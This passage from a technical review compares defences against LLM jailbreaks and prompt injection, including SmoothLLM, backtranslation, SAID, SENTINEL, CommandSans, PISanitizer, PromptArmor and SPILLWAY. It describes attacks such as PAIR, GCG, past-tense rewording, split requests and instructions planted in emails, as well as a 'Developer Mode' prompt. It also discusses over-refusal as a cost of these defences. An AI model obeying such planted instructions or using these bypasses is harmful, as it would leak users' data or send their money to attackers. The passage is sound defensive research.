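|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 6.80 | 42 |
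| Paraphrasing | 16% | 96% | 6.69 | 45 |
| SmoothLLM | 8% | 98% | 5.89 | 128 |
| Backtranslation | 2% | 44% | 6.34 | 87 |

Paraphrasing, SmoothLLM and backtranslation all work against gibberish suffixes. Against PAIR, paraphrasing and SmoothLLM did no better than having no defence. PAIR succeeded slightly more often with them, but the difference was only two or three requests out of 50, which could be chance. Backtranslation roughly halved PAIR's success, even on a model with weak safety training. On GPT-3.5, which refuses more readily, PAIR succeeded 24% of the time against backtranslation, 36% against paraphrasing and 72% against SmoothLLM.

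Backtranslation's main drawback is the added time, since the base model has to answer twice. The second answer only has to be long enough to show whether it is a refusal, and stopping it after 20 tokens cut the average time from 87 seconds to 50. A bad guess at the original prompt can also make the system refuse a harmless request. To limit this, Wang and colleagues ignore any guess that makes the original answer too improbable. Without this filter, Vicuna's quality score falls to 6.11.

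The method depends on the base model refusing harmful requests that are stated plainly, so it would have done little to protect Alpaca. It may also fail when the answer is in a cipher, because the second model might not be able to read it.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons of these defences show mixed results. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which introduces a rival defence, reports an average attack success rate of 35% without protection and 7% with SmoothLLM. One family of attacks, labelled RS, still often succeeded. These are probably the random-search attacks whose success rate Robey and colleagues had reported reducing to nearly zero, so the earlier result may depend on the setup.

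Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *PandaGuard*, with 19 attacks and nine defences of various kinds on 49 models. The defences lowered attack success by about a third to a half, and none was best on every measure. The differences between models were larger than the effect of the defences. With no defence, attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but more than 20% of the time on DeepSeek-R1, so halving DeepSeek-R1's rate would still leave it well above GPT-4o's undefended rate.

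One of the most effective attacks in that test puts the harmful request in the past tense, and it succeeded 13% of the time on average. One of the seven rewrites in semantic smoothing also changes verbs to the past tense, so a rewriting layer could conceivably turn a request that the model would have refused into one that it answers.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) found that one defence, randomly changing characters in the prompt, made jailbreaks succeed more often. The paper tested six defences that screen or alter the input, including SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent text with no adversarial suffix for the character changes to break, and the attackers had not adapted them to any defence.

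One explanation is the arithmetic of the vote. When the harmful request is the whole prompt, a few typos rarely defeat it, so each copy's chance of stopping the attack is far below 0.5. The typos may also make refusals less reliable, as retokenization did for Vicuna. Scoring errors are a third possibility. Robey and colleagues noticed that models sometimes answered badly garbled prompts by saying the question made no sense, and several judges counted this as a jailbreak.

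Pratap and colleagues conclude that, for a given type of attack, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence, which agrees with the results of Shen and colleagues.

Semantic smoothing has also had limited success on newer systems. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested it on two models that take both images and text, against a set of attacks that hide the request in code, ciphers or pictures. With the defence in place, the attacks together still elicited 81% of the forbidden behaviours on one model and 83% on the other, where the undefended rate was 94%. The effect varied widely by attack. On the first model, summarizing destroyed the code template that one attack relied on and cut its success from 59% to 2%, but the success of a cipher attack rose from 1% to 10%. With the defence, the first model also refused 24% of harmless requests and the second refused 50%, although the second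 refused 53% without it.

### Rewriting in image generators

Image generators with millions of users have also rewritten prompts, sometimes deliberately changing what the user asked for. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how ChatGPT rewrote a user's text before sending it to the image model. The rewriting added detail, which tends to produce better pictures, and enforced OpenAI's rules. ChatGPT removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms, and specified attributes of people the user had described only vaguely. OpenAI combined this with refusals by ChatGPT, blocklists, and classifiers for prompts and finished images.

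Rewriting suits image generation better than it suits a chatbot, because an image model can't reply that it won't help, so another component has to refuse or edit the prompt. Some harms also depend on a single detail that the rewriter can remove. Someone who asks for a named politician in a prison cell can still get a picture of a man in a suit in a prison cell, which is far less useful for deceiving anyone. But this edit changes what the prompt means. The system card acknowledges that automatic rewriting can do this and that the result may not match what the user wants.

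Such changes can show up in the image, as had already happened with DALL·E 2, the previous version. In July 2022, *New Scientist* reported that it seemed to be adding words such as "black" or "female" to some prompts about people, as part of OpenAI's effort to make its pictures more diverse. Users had found the hidden words by asking for a person holding a sign but leaving the sign's text unfinished. In some of the pictures, the added words appeared on the sign.

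Google's Gemini failed more seriously in February 2024, when users who asked for German soldiers from 1943 received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. It did not say whether rewriting was responsible. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face who had worked at Google, thought the system might be adding terms to users' prompts without showing them. If so, the rewriter applied a rule that was reasonable for "a doctor" to a prompt whose historical setting already determined what the people should look like.

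## Can a system work out what is really being asked, and judge that?

Intent extraction reduces a prompt to a short statement of what the user is asking for, so that a model can judge the statement instead of the prompt. Suppose a user puts a request for working malware inside three pages of a novel, gives the model a role to play, and adds a string of padding at the end. A good extractor would return something like "Write working malware", which most chat models refuse.

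A system can use the extracted line just to decide whether to answer, without replacing the prompt as a paraphrase does. If the line looks harmless, the base model gets the user's original prompt. A one-line summary of a long programming question leaves out nearly everything in it, but this doesn't affect the user as long as the line still reads like a programming question. Backtranslation uses its guess in the same way.

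An early method, from *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024), needed only two extra instructions. The first told the base model to state the "essential intention" of a prompt without answering it. The second told it to answer in the same conversation, with that intention in mind and within its safety rules. On Vicuna-7B, the average success rate of five attacks fell from 79% to 3%. The time per prompt rose from 10 to 17 seconds, while SmoothLLM took 103. The results on helpfulness were mixed, although Zhang and colleagues claim that the method doesn't compromise it. On AlpacaEval, Vicuna-13B's score rose by two points while Llama 3's fell from 79% to 70%.

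Intention Analysis leaves the jailbreak in the conversation when the model answers, and an attacker who can keep revising the prompt succeeds much more often. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, report that PAIR, an attack that revises its prompts this way, succeeded against it 32% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 60% on GPT-4.1 mini and 89% on Qwen 2.5 7B.

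### SAID

SAID (Safety-Aware Intent Defense), which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAID*, keeps the jailbreak away from the judgement. The base model does all the reading and writing, in three steps:

1. The model reads the prompt and writes one sentence giving the user's core goal. Its instruction is to ignore background stories, examples, formatting tricks and indirect wording, and not to answer. If the prompt is longer than 500 tokens, the system cuts it into segments and distils each one separately. The result is a list of *k* intents.
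2. The system puts a fixed prefix, such as "Can I", in front of each intent and sends it to the model as a fresh question. The model writes at most 100 tokens in reply.
3. The system searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". If any reply contains one, the system refuses the original prompt. Otherwise the model answers the original prompt.

The instruction in the first step doesn't mention harm, because a model primed to look for harm might refuse more innocent requests. The choice of prefix also makes a large difference. The team had another model write 50 candidates, and for each base model they chose the one that led to the most refusals of harmful test questions while keeping answers to harmless ones useful. On Guanaco, "Can I" did well on both measures. A prefix beginning "Could you explain" let through many more harmful requests, and one about feeling sad made the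 model worse at normal tasks.

A short prompt takes one call to distil, *k* calls to probe and one to answer. The instruction asks for a single sentence, so *k* will often be 1, for a total of three calls. A 2,000-token prompt has four segments. If each yields one intent, the prompt takes 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 calls. The added replies are short, and the average time per generated token rose by only 4% to 34%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues caution that short refusals can make a defence look faster on this measure.

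Refusing the whole prompt if the model refuses any single probe helps when one harmful request is hidden among several harmless ones, but it makes false refusals more likely as the number of intents grows. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless intents, and its errors are independent, the system will refuse a harmless prompt with four intents 1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8% of the time. It would refuse a harmless 5,000-token contract, split into ten segments with one intent each, about 18% of the time.

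The team tested SAID on four open models from 2023 against six attacks, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and DeepInception, which puts a harmful request inside nested stories. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how harmful the answers to the attacks were and how good the answers to 800 ordinary prompts were. The table compares SAID with Intention Analysis (IA).

| Model | Harm, no defence | Harm, IA | Harm, SAID | Quality, no defence | Quality, IA | Quality, SAID |
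|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.34 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 3.84 | 3.33 | 3.76 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.55 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.06 | 2.41 | 4.00 |
| Guanaco-13B | 4.16 | 2.26 | 1.27 | 3.66 | 3.28 | 3.39 |
| Vicuna-13B | 3.05 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 4.01 | 3.61 | 3.97 |

On three of the models, the two methods stop attacks about equally well, but SAID does far less damage to ordinary answers, probably because prompts that pass its probes reach the model without an added safety reminder. SAID does worst on Guanaco, as expected, because it relies on the base model's own refusals, and a smaller Guanaco often answered undisguised harmful requests in tests by Jain and colleagues.

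### SENTINEL

An attacker can disguise a request in many ways, but a useful answer still has to be about what was requested. SENTINEL, from *Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), therefore uses the beginning of the answer to locate the request in the prompt.

It cuts the prompt and the answer so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and represents each window by the average of the base model's internal activations for its tokens. It then gives every window a weight, *p* for those in the prompt and *q* for those in the answer, by minimising

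pᵀD₁₂q − α(pᵀD₁₁p + qᵀD₂₂q)

D₁₂ contains the distances between prompt windows and answer windows, so the first term gives more weight to parts of the prompt that resemble parts of the answer. On its own, this term would tend to put all the weight on the closest pair. The second term uses the distances within the prompt (D₁₁) and within the answer (D₂₂) to encourage spreading the weight over windows with different meanings. The team set α to 0.25. If the answer to the malware novel prompt begins with code, passages about the program should get much higher weights than passages about the hero's childhood.

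SENTINEL next deletes the low-weight tokens at five levels of strictness and keeps two different versions of the resulting text. It runs both through the base model and measures how far the activations point along a "refusal direction", which is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If this score exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer and adds a refusal. The check runs after every 10 tokens, up to ten times, so it would miss an answer that turned harmful only after its first 100 tokens.

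Chen, Wang and colleagues tested four open models on HarmBench, a standard set of jailbreak tests, using seven attacks with 300 cases each. On Mistral 7B, the attack success rate fell from 90% to 4% for GCG and from 67% to 2% for PAIR. They claim rates close to 5%, and their results mostly support this. The rate was 5% or lower in 25 of the 28 pairings of model and attack, and the highest was 7.3%, for PAIR on Vicuna.

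SENTINEL refused only 2% to 3% of ordinary harmless questions. On OR-Bench, a set of questions near the boundary between safe and harmful, it refused 21% to 34%, compared with 2% to 16% for the undefended models. Most of the other defences tested refused more, including one that refused 68% on Mistral. Even so, doctors or security researchers, who routinely ask such questions, would probably not accept a refusal rate of one in four.

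The team also attacked SENTINEL with full access to the base model, Vicuna, and the defence, searching for suffixes that would lower the weights on the key words of the harmful request. When they forced only a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is the way to", the weights fell, but the answers often drifted off topic or became gibberish. When they also forced the answer to stay on topic, the key words got high weights again. The attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time in both cases. This is good evidence that a useful answer reveals the request, at least when the answer is in ordinary language. None of the seven HarmBench attacks asked for the answer in a cipher, which might hide the match between the answer and the request.

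Like linear probes, SENTINEL needs access to the base model's activations. SAID needs only text input and output, so it also works with models that a company uses through an API.

### Answering the extracted request, or training a model to state it

*CCFC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, Core & Core-Full-Core, that answers the extracted request as well as judging it. The base model answers both the extracted request alone and a longer prompt that has the extracted request before and after the original text. The system refuses if either answer is a refusal or if a harm check flags either one. Otherwise, the user gets the answer to the longer prompt. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of the DeepInception attack from 100% to 2%. The paper's table gives 6% or less for each of the four attacks, although its text gives slightly different figures for three of them.

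CCFC instructs its extractor to find the "core harmful intent" of a prompt, which presumes that there is one. The extractor could therefore make an innocent prompt sound worse than it was. Quality scores on 500 ordinary instructions barely changed, so this is probably rare for everyday questions.

Intent-FT, by Yeo and colleagues, fine-tunes the base model instead of adding a layer around it. They trained the two open models to write down the user's intent before every answer, using 100 disguised harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. PAIR then succeeded 19% of the time on Llama, 22% on Qwen and 40% on GPT-4.1 mini, well below its rates against Intention Analysis. In the worst case, an attack allowed 200 attempts still succeeded 49% of the time on Qwen. These figures count only answers that a judge model scored 10 out of 10 for harm, so they leave out somewhat less harmful answers.

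In a further experiment, they gave the original models the same prompts used in successful PAIR attacks, adding the intents that the fine-tuned models had written for them. Jailbreaks became much rarer on Llama and almost disappeared on GPT-4.1 mini, but Qwen improved little. A developer of a compound system could therefore run a trained extractor as a separate stage, provided that the base model reliably refuses when the intent is stated plainly.

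### Requests split into harmless parts

Someone who wants to steal bank passwords could ask for a polite notice about unusual account activity, then the code for a login page, then advice on sending bulk email. An accurate one-line summary of each request would look harmless.

Some attacks split a request within a single prompt and have the model reassemble it. SENTINEL's tests included one such attack, which succeeded 12% to 17% of the time without the defence and 2% to 5% with it. The undefended rate was low because the models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, often couldn't reassemble the request. Larger models would probably manage it more often, so the test may understate the threat.

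SAID could do badly here. It distils each segment of a long prompt separately and probes each intent alone, so no step checks the intent of the prompt as a whole. Splitting the prompt did help against DeepInception, perhaps because at least one segment contained a recognisably harmful request.

Another option is to record how a prompt is built. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), the extractor lists every block of content and notes whether the prompt encodes, splits or reassembles anything. It has instructions not to judge harm or guess at motives. A later stage can then treat elaborate assembly as a warning sign, even when each block looks harmless.

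When a request is spread over several messages, the extractor has to read the whole conversation. The intent analyser in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) does this because malicious intent may emerge gradually. It takes a majority vote over several judgements and analyses the query again if the margin is less than two votes. Reading the whole conversation would catch the password thief only if all three requests came in the same one. If the thief starts a new conversation for each request, no single conversation contains the whole plan.

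### Questions that depend on their context

Suppose a nurse on a poisons helpline writes that a caller's child has swallowed some tablets, and asks how many would be fatal. An extractor told to ignore background stories, as SAID's is, might return "Find out the fatal dose of a medicine". The base model may well refuse that request, even though the full message gives a good reason to answer.

Keeping the context would help the nurse, but a poisoner can type the same sentence. Hu and colleagues give an example of this risk, in which an attack asked for a tutorial on hacking government databases as part of a video game. The extractor kept the words "in a fictional video game scenario", even though its instructions were to drop role-play. The base model then answered the extracted question with harmless advice on writing such a tutorial. But when it received the full prompt, it began to explain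 the hacking. Only the harm check on that second answer stopped the attack.

Rewording the extractor's instructions can't settle such cases, because nothing in the prompt proves that its story is true. Outside evidence might help, such as a hospital login confirming that the user is a nurse.

Wrong refusals can be very common when harmless questions look suspicious. *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Intention Analysis on innocent questions with alarming words and on everyday questions disguised with jailbreak techniques. Intention Analysis refused 35% of these questions. SAID's tests used everyday prompts, so we can't tell much from its good quality scores about how it would treat the nurse.

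Xiang and colleagues propose extracting the disguise instead of the request. Their system, EDDF, summarises a prompt's strategy, for example that it assigns the model an amoral personality and tells it to disregard ethical rules. It looks for similar strategies in a database of known attacks and gives the closest examples to a language model, which makes the final decision. A harmless question in a role-play can therefore still pass. EDDF wrongly refused 2% of the harmless questions and let through about 6% of the attacks. But the team built the database from the same attacks used in the first test, and made the second test by reworking those attacks. EDDF might miss more attacks whose strategies are unlike any in the database.

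### Misleading the extractor

The extractor is usually a language model too, and it reads text that the attacker wrote. In an example of Intention Analysis from Chen, Wang and colleagues, the model received a prompt to switch to "Developer Mode" and write a post against masks and vaccines. It first stated the intention correctly, but then wrote the post in the same reply and refused only in the second stage. A system that hid the first reply from the user would have been safe in this case. In a shortened version of the method, where the model analyses the intention and answers in a single reply, a similar prompt produced steps for stealing enriched uranium.

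An extractor can also fail less visibly by returning a harmless but false line, such as "The user wants feedback on a novel". In SAID, the probe would clear this line, and the base model would then receive the original prompt with the jailbreak intact, because SAID passes on the original to protect the quality of ordinary answers. A system could instead answer only the extracted line, which would remove the jailbreak but also lose details from users' prompts, as paraphrasing does.

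To get past SAID, a single prompt must both mislead the extractor and jailbreak the base model. The same model fills both roles, so a trick that works on it in one may also work in the other. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed attacks and left adaptive ones to future work. An automated attacker like PAIR could search by trial and error for a prompt that does both.

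## Can planted instructions be removed from documents and tool results?

Input rewriting and intent extraction work on the user's prompt, but a defence against prompt injection has to work on untrusted content. Sanitization deletes or masks the suspect parts of this content and passes on the rest. For example, an assistant can still pay a plumber without seeing a planted instruction to forward the user's inbox. In published tests, sanitization has cut attack success rates from between a third and a half to a few percent or less, although few of those attacks were adapted to the defence. It is much less effective against false statements, and it can delete instructions that the user wants the assistant to follow.

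### Marking untrusted text

A milder approach, spotlighting, keeps all of the text and marks it as untrusted. A developer can put delimiters around the plumber's email and explain in the prompt that everything between them is data. The developer can also encode the email, for example in Base64, and warn the model not to follow any instructions it finds after decoding, but this only suits models that can decode reliably.

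Results for spotlighting vary widely. *CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) cites a fall in attack success from over 50% to under 2% in the original tests. Later tests found much smaller falls, from 54.5% to 51.5% on AgentDojo in *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and from 30.5% to 28.3% on average in *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026). Both later tests used delimiters, so encoding might do better.

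A warning could make a model better at telling planted instructions from real ones, or it could just make the model more cautious about everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate these two effects for refusals. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to a model. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, FA is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, then

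d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better, and a lower c means it refuses more of both. Prompts that stressed refusing gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that stressed answering. If d′ stays at 2.4, close to the study's average, lowering c from 0.55 to 0.30 raises the refusal rate from 74% to 82% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. More detailed prompts also lowered c but didn't reliably change d′.

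These results only partly apply to prompt injection, because they measure whether models refuse harmful requests from users, not whether they ignore instructions in an email. The three newest models were also tested on only 28 to 30 requests each. One group of prompts told models to treat emails, web pages and tool results as untrusted data, and the share of responses that visibly did so rose from 0.23% to 0.96%. But the judge model counted only responses that explicitly separated instructions from data, so a model that silently ignored a planted instruction would not have counted. Gupta and Tanwisuth leave open whether their findings hold for agents.

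Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in *PISanitizer*. They planted instructions in long documents and warned Llama 3.1 8B to ignore any instructions there. Averaged over six datasets, a handwritten attack succeeded 73% of the time with the warning and 74% without it. The warning also barely changed performance on clean documents, so in this test it made the model no better at recognizing planted instructions and no more cautious overall.

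### Deleting whatever addresses an AI system

CommandSans, by Das and colleagues, labels each token in a tool result as part of an instruction to an AI system or not, and deletes those that are. Most emails contain no such instructions, so the deletions should rarely affect ordinary tasks. Detectors usually try to decide whether a text is malicious, which depends on context, but CommandSans does not need to.

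This approach also makes training data easier to find. Das and colleagues took 4,000 harmless samples from existing collections of instructions and tool calls, and had GPT-4 mark the parts addressed to an AI. In samples of 100 that they checked by hand, they disagreed with less than 5% of the labels on average. They then trained a small model (279 million parameters) to reproduce the labels. They chose a model that can label text but can't follow instructions, because an attacker could otherwise give orders to the sanitizer itself. When they tried GPT-4 as the sanitizer, an attack of this kind got past it.

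In the invoice example, CommandSans should treat the plumber's email like this:

| Part of the email | Addressed to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The amount due for the repair | The user | Stays |
| A request to pay a given account by Friday | The user | Stays |
| A request to quote the invoice number | The user | Stays |
| An order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger | The user's AI assistant | Deleted |

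One very similar training sample is a letter that asks its recipient to post some documents and make a payment, followed by a note telling the email assistant to send bank statements to an attacker. GPT-4 marked only the note.

The table below shows AgentDojo results for a version that was also trained on about 5,000 artificial tool results, some containing malicious text. Without those tool results in training, attack success on GPT-4o was 5.8%.

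| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CommandSans | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CommandSans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

Das and colleagues describe the loss of usefulness as insignificant. With the defense, GPT-4o completed eight more of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, Claude four fewer and Gemini five fewer. Some of this may be chance, but a small loss on Claude and Gemini, the two stronger models, is also plausible. Das and colleagues also tested an alternative, a detector that blocked the agent whenever it found a suspected injection. It stopped every attack, but GPT-4o then completed only 7% of ordinary tasks.

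They also trained a similar small model to delete malicious text rather than text addressed to an AI. With this model, attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded 22% of the time. This supports their choice to label text addressed to an AI, but the two models also had different training data, which may explain part of the gap.

CommandSans did less well on BIPIA, a benchmark with varied instructions hidden in emails, tables, news and code. Attack success fell from 57% to 14% with the version trained only on harmless samples, but only to 27% with the version given extra training, even though that training had helped on AgentDojo. Neither version made much difference on questions about code, where CommandSans removed the instructions but left the malicious code that came with them.

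Das and colleagues also invited experts to attack an email agent protected by CommandSans. The experts had CommandSans's source code, but not its trained weights, and could see which parts of each email it deleted. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 34.4% against the agent without a defence. Das and colleagues then retrained CommandSans on what they had learned and report a success rate of 1.7%, but they measured this on attacks they already knew about.

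### Finding instructions by trying to follow them

PISanitizer, by Geng and colleagues, is designed for long documents, where a planted instruction may be one sentence among thousands of words. It gives Llama 3.1 8B the document and tells it to follow any instructions in the text. The model generates only one token, so it never carries them out. PISanitizer then checks which parts of the document most influenced that token.

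It measures this influence with attention weights, the numbers inside a language model that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Each layer of the model has several sets of these weights, called heads. For token *k* in the document, PISanitizer averages the weights over the H heads in each layer and keeps the highest average from any layer:

s(k) = max over layers *l* of (1/H) Σₕ a(k, *l*, h)

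Taking the maximum across layers preserves a strong signal that averaging would dilute. If a token has an average weight of 0.32 in one of 32 layers and zero in the others, the mean over all layers is 0.01, but the maximum is 0.32.

An instruction is usually a run of neighbouring tokens, so the software smooths the scores and merges peaks that are close together. It deletes the passage with the highest peak if that peak exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the process until it finds nothing to delete, up to five times.

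Geng and colleagues argue that this puts attackers in a dilemma, because an instruction that controls a model more effectively should also attract more attention and be easier to find. Consistent with this, GCG, the automated attack that adds an optimised suffix, succeeded between 82% and 100% of the time on six datasets, but at most 2% of the time after PISanitizer had processed the documents. In the team's own adaptive tests, attacks succeeded 0% to 4% of the time, against 35% to 82% without a defence, but these tests used only one dataset and one 8-billion-parameter model.

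When a document contained an attack, PISanitizer removed about 90% of the planted tokens, but about 20% of the tokens it deleted were not part of the attack. A summary can still be useful without a few words, but code is more sensitive to deletions. On a code completion task, the quality score fell from 0.42 on files without an attack to between 0.35 and 0.40 on attacked files that PISanitizer had sanitized. PISanitizer removed less than one token on average from documents without an attack.

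### Giving the job to a language model

PromptArmor, by Shi and colleagues, uses an ordinary language model as a guard, with no extra training. The guard is prompted to check a tool result for injected instructions and quote any it finds. Software then finds the quoted words in the original text, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them.

With GPT-4.1 as both agent and guard, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 54.5% to zero. The guard missed 0.13% of contaminated tool results and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. So GPT-4.1 could recognise planted instructions almost every time when this was its only job, even though it often followed them when working as an agent. GPT-3.5 was a much weaker guard, wrongly flagging 11% of clean results and leaving attack success at 6.8%.

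Shi and colleagues report that PromptArmor also withstood attacks designed to get around it. Das and colleagues would expect it to be vulnerable, since an attacker can also give instructions to a guard that can follow them. Their successful attack on GPT-4 shows that this can happen, but it used a different prompt, so it doesn't show how often PromptArmor would fail.

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to remove planted instructions. DataFilter reads the user's request and the untrusted text, then writes a cleaned version of the text. It was trained on clean and contaminated texts, each paired with the correct output. On average over several benchmarks, it lowered attack success from more than 40% to 2.2% and reduced usefulness by 1.0%. In the same tests, PromptArmor left attack success at 5.9% and reduced usefulness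 by 4.1%. Wang and colleagues didn't test optimised attacks such as GCG, and acknowledge that the most sophisticated attacks may get through.

DataFilter writes out the whole text again, so it could in principle change a digit in the plumber's account number. CommandSans can delete a digit but can't replace it with another.

Geng and colleagues compared several of these defences on long documents. The attack success rates in this table are averages of their results on six datasets. The last column is the accuracy on clean documents in a task where the model had to find the paragraph that matched a summary.

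| Defence | Handwritten attack | GCG attack | Finding the right paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 95% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 73% | 99% | 98% |
| PromptArmor | 56% | 92% | 100% |
| DataFilter | 21% | 20% | 33% |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.7% | 100% |

PromptArmor and DataFilter did far worse here than in their own papers. One likely reason is that the documents were long, while DataFilter was trained mainly for shorter tool results. Another is that the team that built PISanitizer ran this comparison and had to write its own version of PromptArmor because there was no public code. The team also optimised the GCG attacks against the base model rather than against each defence. Developers should probably test a sanitizer on documents as long as the ones it will handle.

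### Checking the target separately

If a sanitizer is the only defence, nothing stops an instruction that it misses. SPILLWAY, by Lim and colleagues, therefore adds a separate check on the recipients, accounts or files that an action would affect.

Its sanitizer applies fixed rules and uses no model. It removes forged conversation turns, text that addresses the agent about its task, dictated tool calls, and claims that a payee's account has changed. It keeps a record of the instructions it deletes.

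The target check relies on how tools organise their results. When a tool returns an email, the sender's address arrives in its own labelled field, while the body arrives as free text. Attackers can usually write whatever they like in the body, but they have much less control over the labelled fields. The check allows an action if each of its targets meets one of these conditions:

- The user named it in the request.
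- A tool that only reads data returned it in an identity field, such as sender or recipient, and it doesn't also appear in free text.
- One of a few fixed rules covers it, for example because the user clearly described whose address to use.

A local language model then reviews some of the refused actions. It can restore an action only if the user's task implies its recipient and the user asked for that action and its content.

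Lim and colleagues separate the sanitizer from the target check because they fail in different ways. A sanitizer that matches wording can miss an instruction in new wording. Rewording doesn't help an attacker get past the target check, because the stranger's address is still in free text and the user never mentioned it. But a model that has read the order may keep trying to forward the inbox and never pay the plumber. Adding the sanitizer to the target check raised the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points in both the Slack and travel domains of AgentDojo.

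The sanitizer also limits the reviewing model's mistakes. In one test without it, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the reviewing model approved a transfer to the attacker's account. When the sanitizer was used, it deleted the text containing that account, and SPILLWAY never sends targets found in deleted text to the reviewing model for approval.

The plumber's own account number is a hard case for this design. It appears in the body of the email and the user hasn't typed it, so the target check would probably refuse the payment at first. The reviewing model would then approve or reject it.

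Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini and two Qwen models. With SPILLWAY, none of 2,847 attack attempts succeeded, compared with 30.5% without it, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 54.0% to 52.2%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit *p* on the true success rate is about 0.1%, found by solving (1 − *p*)²⁸⁴⁷ = 0.05. This limit applies only to the same attack template, which one of the sanitizer's rules was written to recognise. But the target check doesn't rely on that rule, and it stopped every attack on Qwen3 8B even without the sanitizer.

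Lim and colleagues also replayed machine-generated attacks from other researchers. One set succeeded 56.8% of the time against an undefended agent and 0.6% of the time against one protected by SPILLWAY, although the protected agent completed only 26% of its tasks under that attack. Nobody had adapted these attacks to SPILLWAY, and adaptation can make a large difference. Lim and colleagues note that adaptive attacks raised the success rate against another sanitizer, a firewall on tool outputs, to 30% in the Slack domain.

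### Instructions that the user wants followed

Manuals, recipes and to-do lists consist mostly of instructions, so a sanitizer that deleted every instruction would leave very little. Wang and colleagues use an AgentDojo email that lists tasks for the week to explain why DataFilter reads the user's request. The assistant needs the tasks as information if the user asks for a summary of the list, but has to carry them out if the user asks it to do everything on the list. The email is the same in both cases, so only the request shows what the assistant should do.

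CommandSans would usually keep such a list, because its items address a person. One of the examples that Das and colleagues gave GPT-4 marks a message to the AI but not the man's to-do list that comes before it. But some legitimate instructions address AI systems. For example, a software project may include a file with an instruction for coding assistants to run the tests before they change anything. CommandSans would delete that instruction, even if the user had asked the assistant to follow the project's rules.

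Keeping everything addressed to a person is also risky. If the plumber's email asked the *user* to send bank statements, CommandSans would leave the request in. An assistant that the user had told to "deal with my email" might then send the statements.

PISanitizer could have more trouble with a manual, because it looks for text that makes a model act, whatever the user asked for. Geng and colleagues assume that documents generally contain no instructions, which is mostly true of the research papers, news and government reports in their datasets. A repair manual does contain instructions, and PISanitizer might delete the steps that the user wanted to read.

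Lim and colleagues tested SPILLWAY on AgentDyn, where many tasks require the agent to send something to a recipient named in a tool result. With GPT-4o mini, the agent completed 36% to 59% of tasks under attack, depending on the domain, and no attack succeeded. They give no figures for an undefended agent on these tasks, so it isn't clear how much SPILLWAY reduces task completion.

### False statements

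The forged plumber's invoice that could get past Ryt AI's format checks could also get past a sanitizer, because it contains a false account number but no planted instruction. CommandSans would have nothing to delete, and PromptArmor would have no conflict to detect, since the user asked to pay the invoice.

SPILLWAY's rule against changed payee details covers one version of this fraud by removing both the claim that the account has changed and the new account number. It would also remove an honest notice from a plumber who had switched banks, and the assistant might then pay the old account or not pay at all. None of the ordinary text in AgentDojo matches this rule, so tests on that benchmark can't show how often the rule would remove honest notices. The rule matches only text that claims a change, so it would miss a forged invoice that simply states the false number.

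The target check wouldn't resolve this case either. It would probably refuse a forged account number in the body of an email, but it would refuse the real one for the same reason. The reviewing model would then have to judge two payments that both fit the user's request. No check on targets can detect false content in an answer or harmful content sent to a legitimate recipient, so Lim and colleagues don't claim to prevent these. Extracting only the amount and the account number, as Ryt AI does, wouldn't help either.

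## Can the system pass on only the facts it needs?

A sanitizer deletes whatever looks like an attack from the plumber's email. With typed extraction, the system first specifies the values the task needs, such as an amount and an account number, then takes only those from the email and discards the text. An instruction to forward the inbox is neither an amount nor an account number, so it shouldn't reach the model that has access to the tools, however the attacker words it.

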